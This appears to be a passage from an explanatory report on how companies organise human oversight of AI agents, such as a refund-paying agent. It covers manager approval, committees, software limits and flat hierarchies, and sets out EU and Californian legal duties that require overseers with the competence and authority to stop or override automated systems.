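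When managers approve AI agents separately, nobody keeps track of all the agents in the company. Forty managers could each approve a sensible agent that pays refunds, and nobody would know that the company had forty of them.

Managers also have interests of their own. In an experiment described in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2,000 British and American managers watched videos about AI. Those who learned that it could displace workers became 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt or recommend it. These were stated intentions, but they suggest that a manager might refuse a useful agent to protect her team or herself. Half of chief human resources officers were not confident that their managers could guide workers' use of AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Half of CHROs not confident managers can guide AI use by workers*.

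#### Limits built into the software

The company could automate some of this work by setting the agent to stop when its daily refunds rise 20% above normal. That would catch an agent that started paying everybody, but it would miss the policy error, which raises daily spending only from $28,500 to $30,000. To catch that error, somebody who knows the new policy still has to look at individual refunds.

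### What firms do now

Little research compares these arrangements, and most surveys cover only whether a company has any rules. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 40% of people in the Melbourne and KPMG survey said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 21% of the 1,020 employees in a May 2026 online poll had clear guidelines for their own role. General policies appear to be more common than rules that would tell a salesperson whether an agent may pay refunds. Many companies probably have no settled arrangement, which leaves the decision to line managers and their staff.

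Companies can also combine employee discretion with central review. Lambda, the insurer in Armstrong and Shah's study, let staff find their own uses for a chatbot but sent proposals for new applications to a central team. This division makes sense as long as the chatbot can only give answers. Once it can send emails or change records, an employee trying out a new use may be setting up something the central team would have wanted to review.

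Oversight is also becoming part of ordinary jobs. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers to describe new tasks that chatbots had created for them, 35% of the AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some legal staff were writing their employer's rules on AI use. So companies can add a good deal of oversight without adding a layer of management, although workers who check output may not have the right to stop the system that produced it.

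### When the middle layer is thin

Each arrangement depends on people a company may cut when it flattens its hierarchy. Suppose every employee proposes one new use of AI each quarter, and a manager needs two hours to assess each proposal. With ten direct reports, she spends 20 hours a quarter. With 50, as in Meta's engineering unit, she spends 100 hours, or nearly a day a week, on top of checking what the approved tools produce. She will probably approve most proposals unread or pass them to the committee, whose queue then grows faster.

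Flat companies struggle to find reviewers within their units because the job suits experienced middle managers, who know the work and have some influence with the director. Committees can lose members too. Cloudflare's cuts, for example, included lawyers and internal auditors as well as middle managers. Such cuts could weaken all three arrangements at once.

A system can also become harder to stop because nobody is left to do its work. If a person needs five minutes for each refund, the retailer needs about five full-time staff to replace the agent. If it has dismissed those staff and the manager who trained them, customers will have to wait when the agent is switched off. Whoever has the authority to stop the agent will then be reluctant to do so, and may leave it running with a known fault. Switching it off also doesn't reverse refunds already paid. TinyFish notes that no single control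 stops an agent, withdraws its access and reverses its effects.

One advantage of a flat company is that a salesperson who notices an AI agent issuing wrong refunds has fewer people to convince before she reaches someone who can act, and none of them can hide the problem to protect a project. The company could also let any employee pause an agent, as some factories let any worker stop the production line. That would truly decentralise control, and it would protect the company better than another approval step if the people who notice faults are the junior staff who are already wary of AI.

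### What the law requires

Most employment rules on AI would not cover the refund agent, because it makes decisions about customers. They would become relevant if the retailer used the agent's records to rank its sales staff or decide whom to dismiss.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats many systems used to recruit, promote, dismiss, monitor or evaluate workers as high-risk. Under Article 26, an employer using such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. The employer must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works and normally keep its automatic records for at least six months. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights,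 it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

Under Article 14, suppliers have a matching duty to build these systems so that the person overseeing them can disregard or reverse a result and interrupt the system. An employer cannot meet its own duty if the system has a stop button but the person overseeing it is not allowed to use it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment. The number of employers affected is growing. In 2025, 18% of the German companies surveyed for *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* used AI in human resources and another 7% were testing it, though not all of these uses would count as high-risk.

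#### The Platform Work Directive

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery services, even when the workers are self-employed. These companies must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The company may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. This strengthens the position of a reviewer who reports to, for example, the sales director. Article 26 of the AI Act has no equivalent protection.

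A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of such decisions, and the company has two weeks to reply.

#### Data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissal. There are exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually still demand human intervention and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

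Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, employers cannot avoid Article 22 by having somebody approve whatever the software recommends. The oversight must be meaningful, not a "token gesture", and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

#### California

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California has rules under its consumer privacy law, which also protects employees of the larger businesses it covers. The rules apply when a business uses technology to make important decisions, such as hiring, assigning work, setting pay or dismissing someone, without human involvement. The business must tell people in advance, explain how the technology works and, in some cases, let them opt out. Businesses that already use this technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

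A business that wants to avoid these duties must involve a person in the decision. To count as involved, that person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

#### Why the rules need both knowledge and power

All four sets of rules depend on one person having both qualities. If a broken scanner gives a worker a low score, his supervisor may see the cause but be unable to change the score, while the director at head office who can change it won't know about the fault unless somebody tells her. Some managers in the OECD's survey could not follow their software's logic or tell who was accountable for its mistakes. Their firms would struggle to name a person who meets the European or Californian standard.

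People who can overrule a system but don't know enough to judge it can also make decisions worse. Managers who overruled a hiring test, for example, chose people who left their jobs sooner. This is a good reason for the law to require competence and training, but the rules let employers decide how much is enough.

These rules require enough people with enough time to do the job, but none of them requires a company to keep a particular layer of management. A specialist could do the job as well as a manager. Suppose software recommends disciplinary action in 30 cases a week at each of a company's 40 warehouses. If each warehouse has a manager with the authority to decide, she can spend 20 minutes on each case and finish in ten hours. If the company removes those managers and assigns all 1,200 cases to one director, she has two minutes for each in a 40-hour week, even if she does nothing else.
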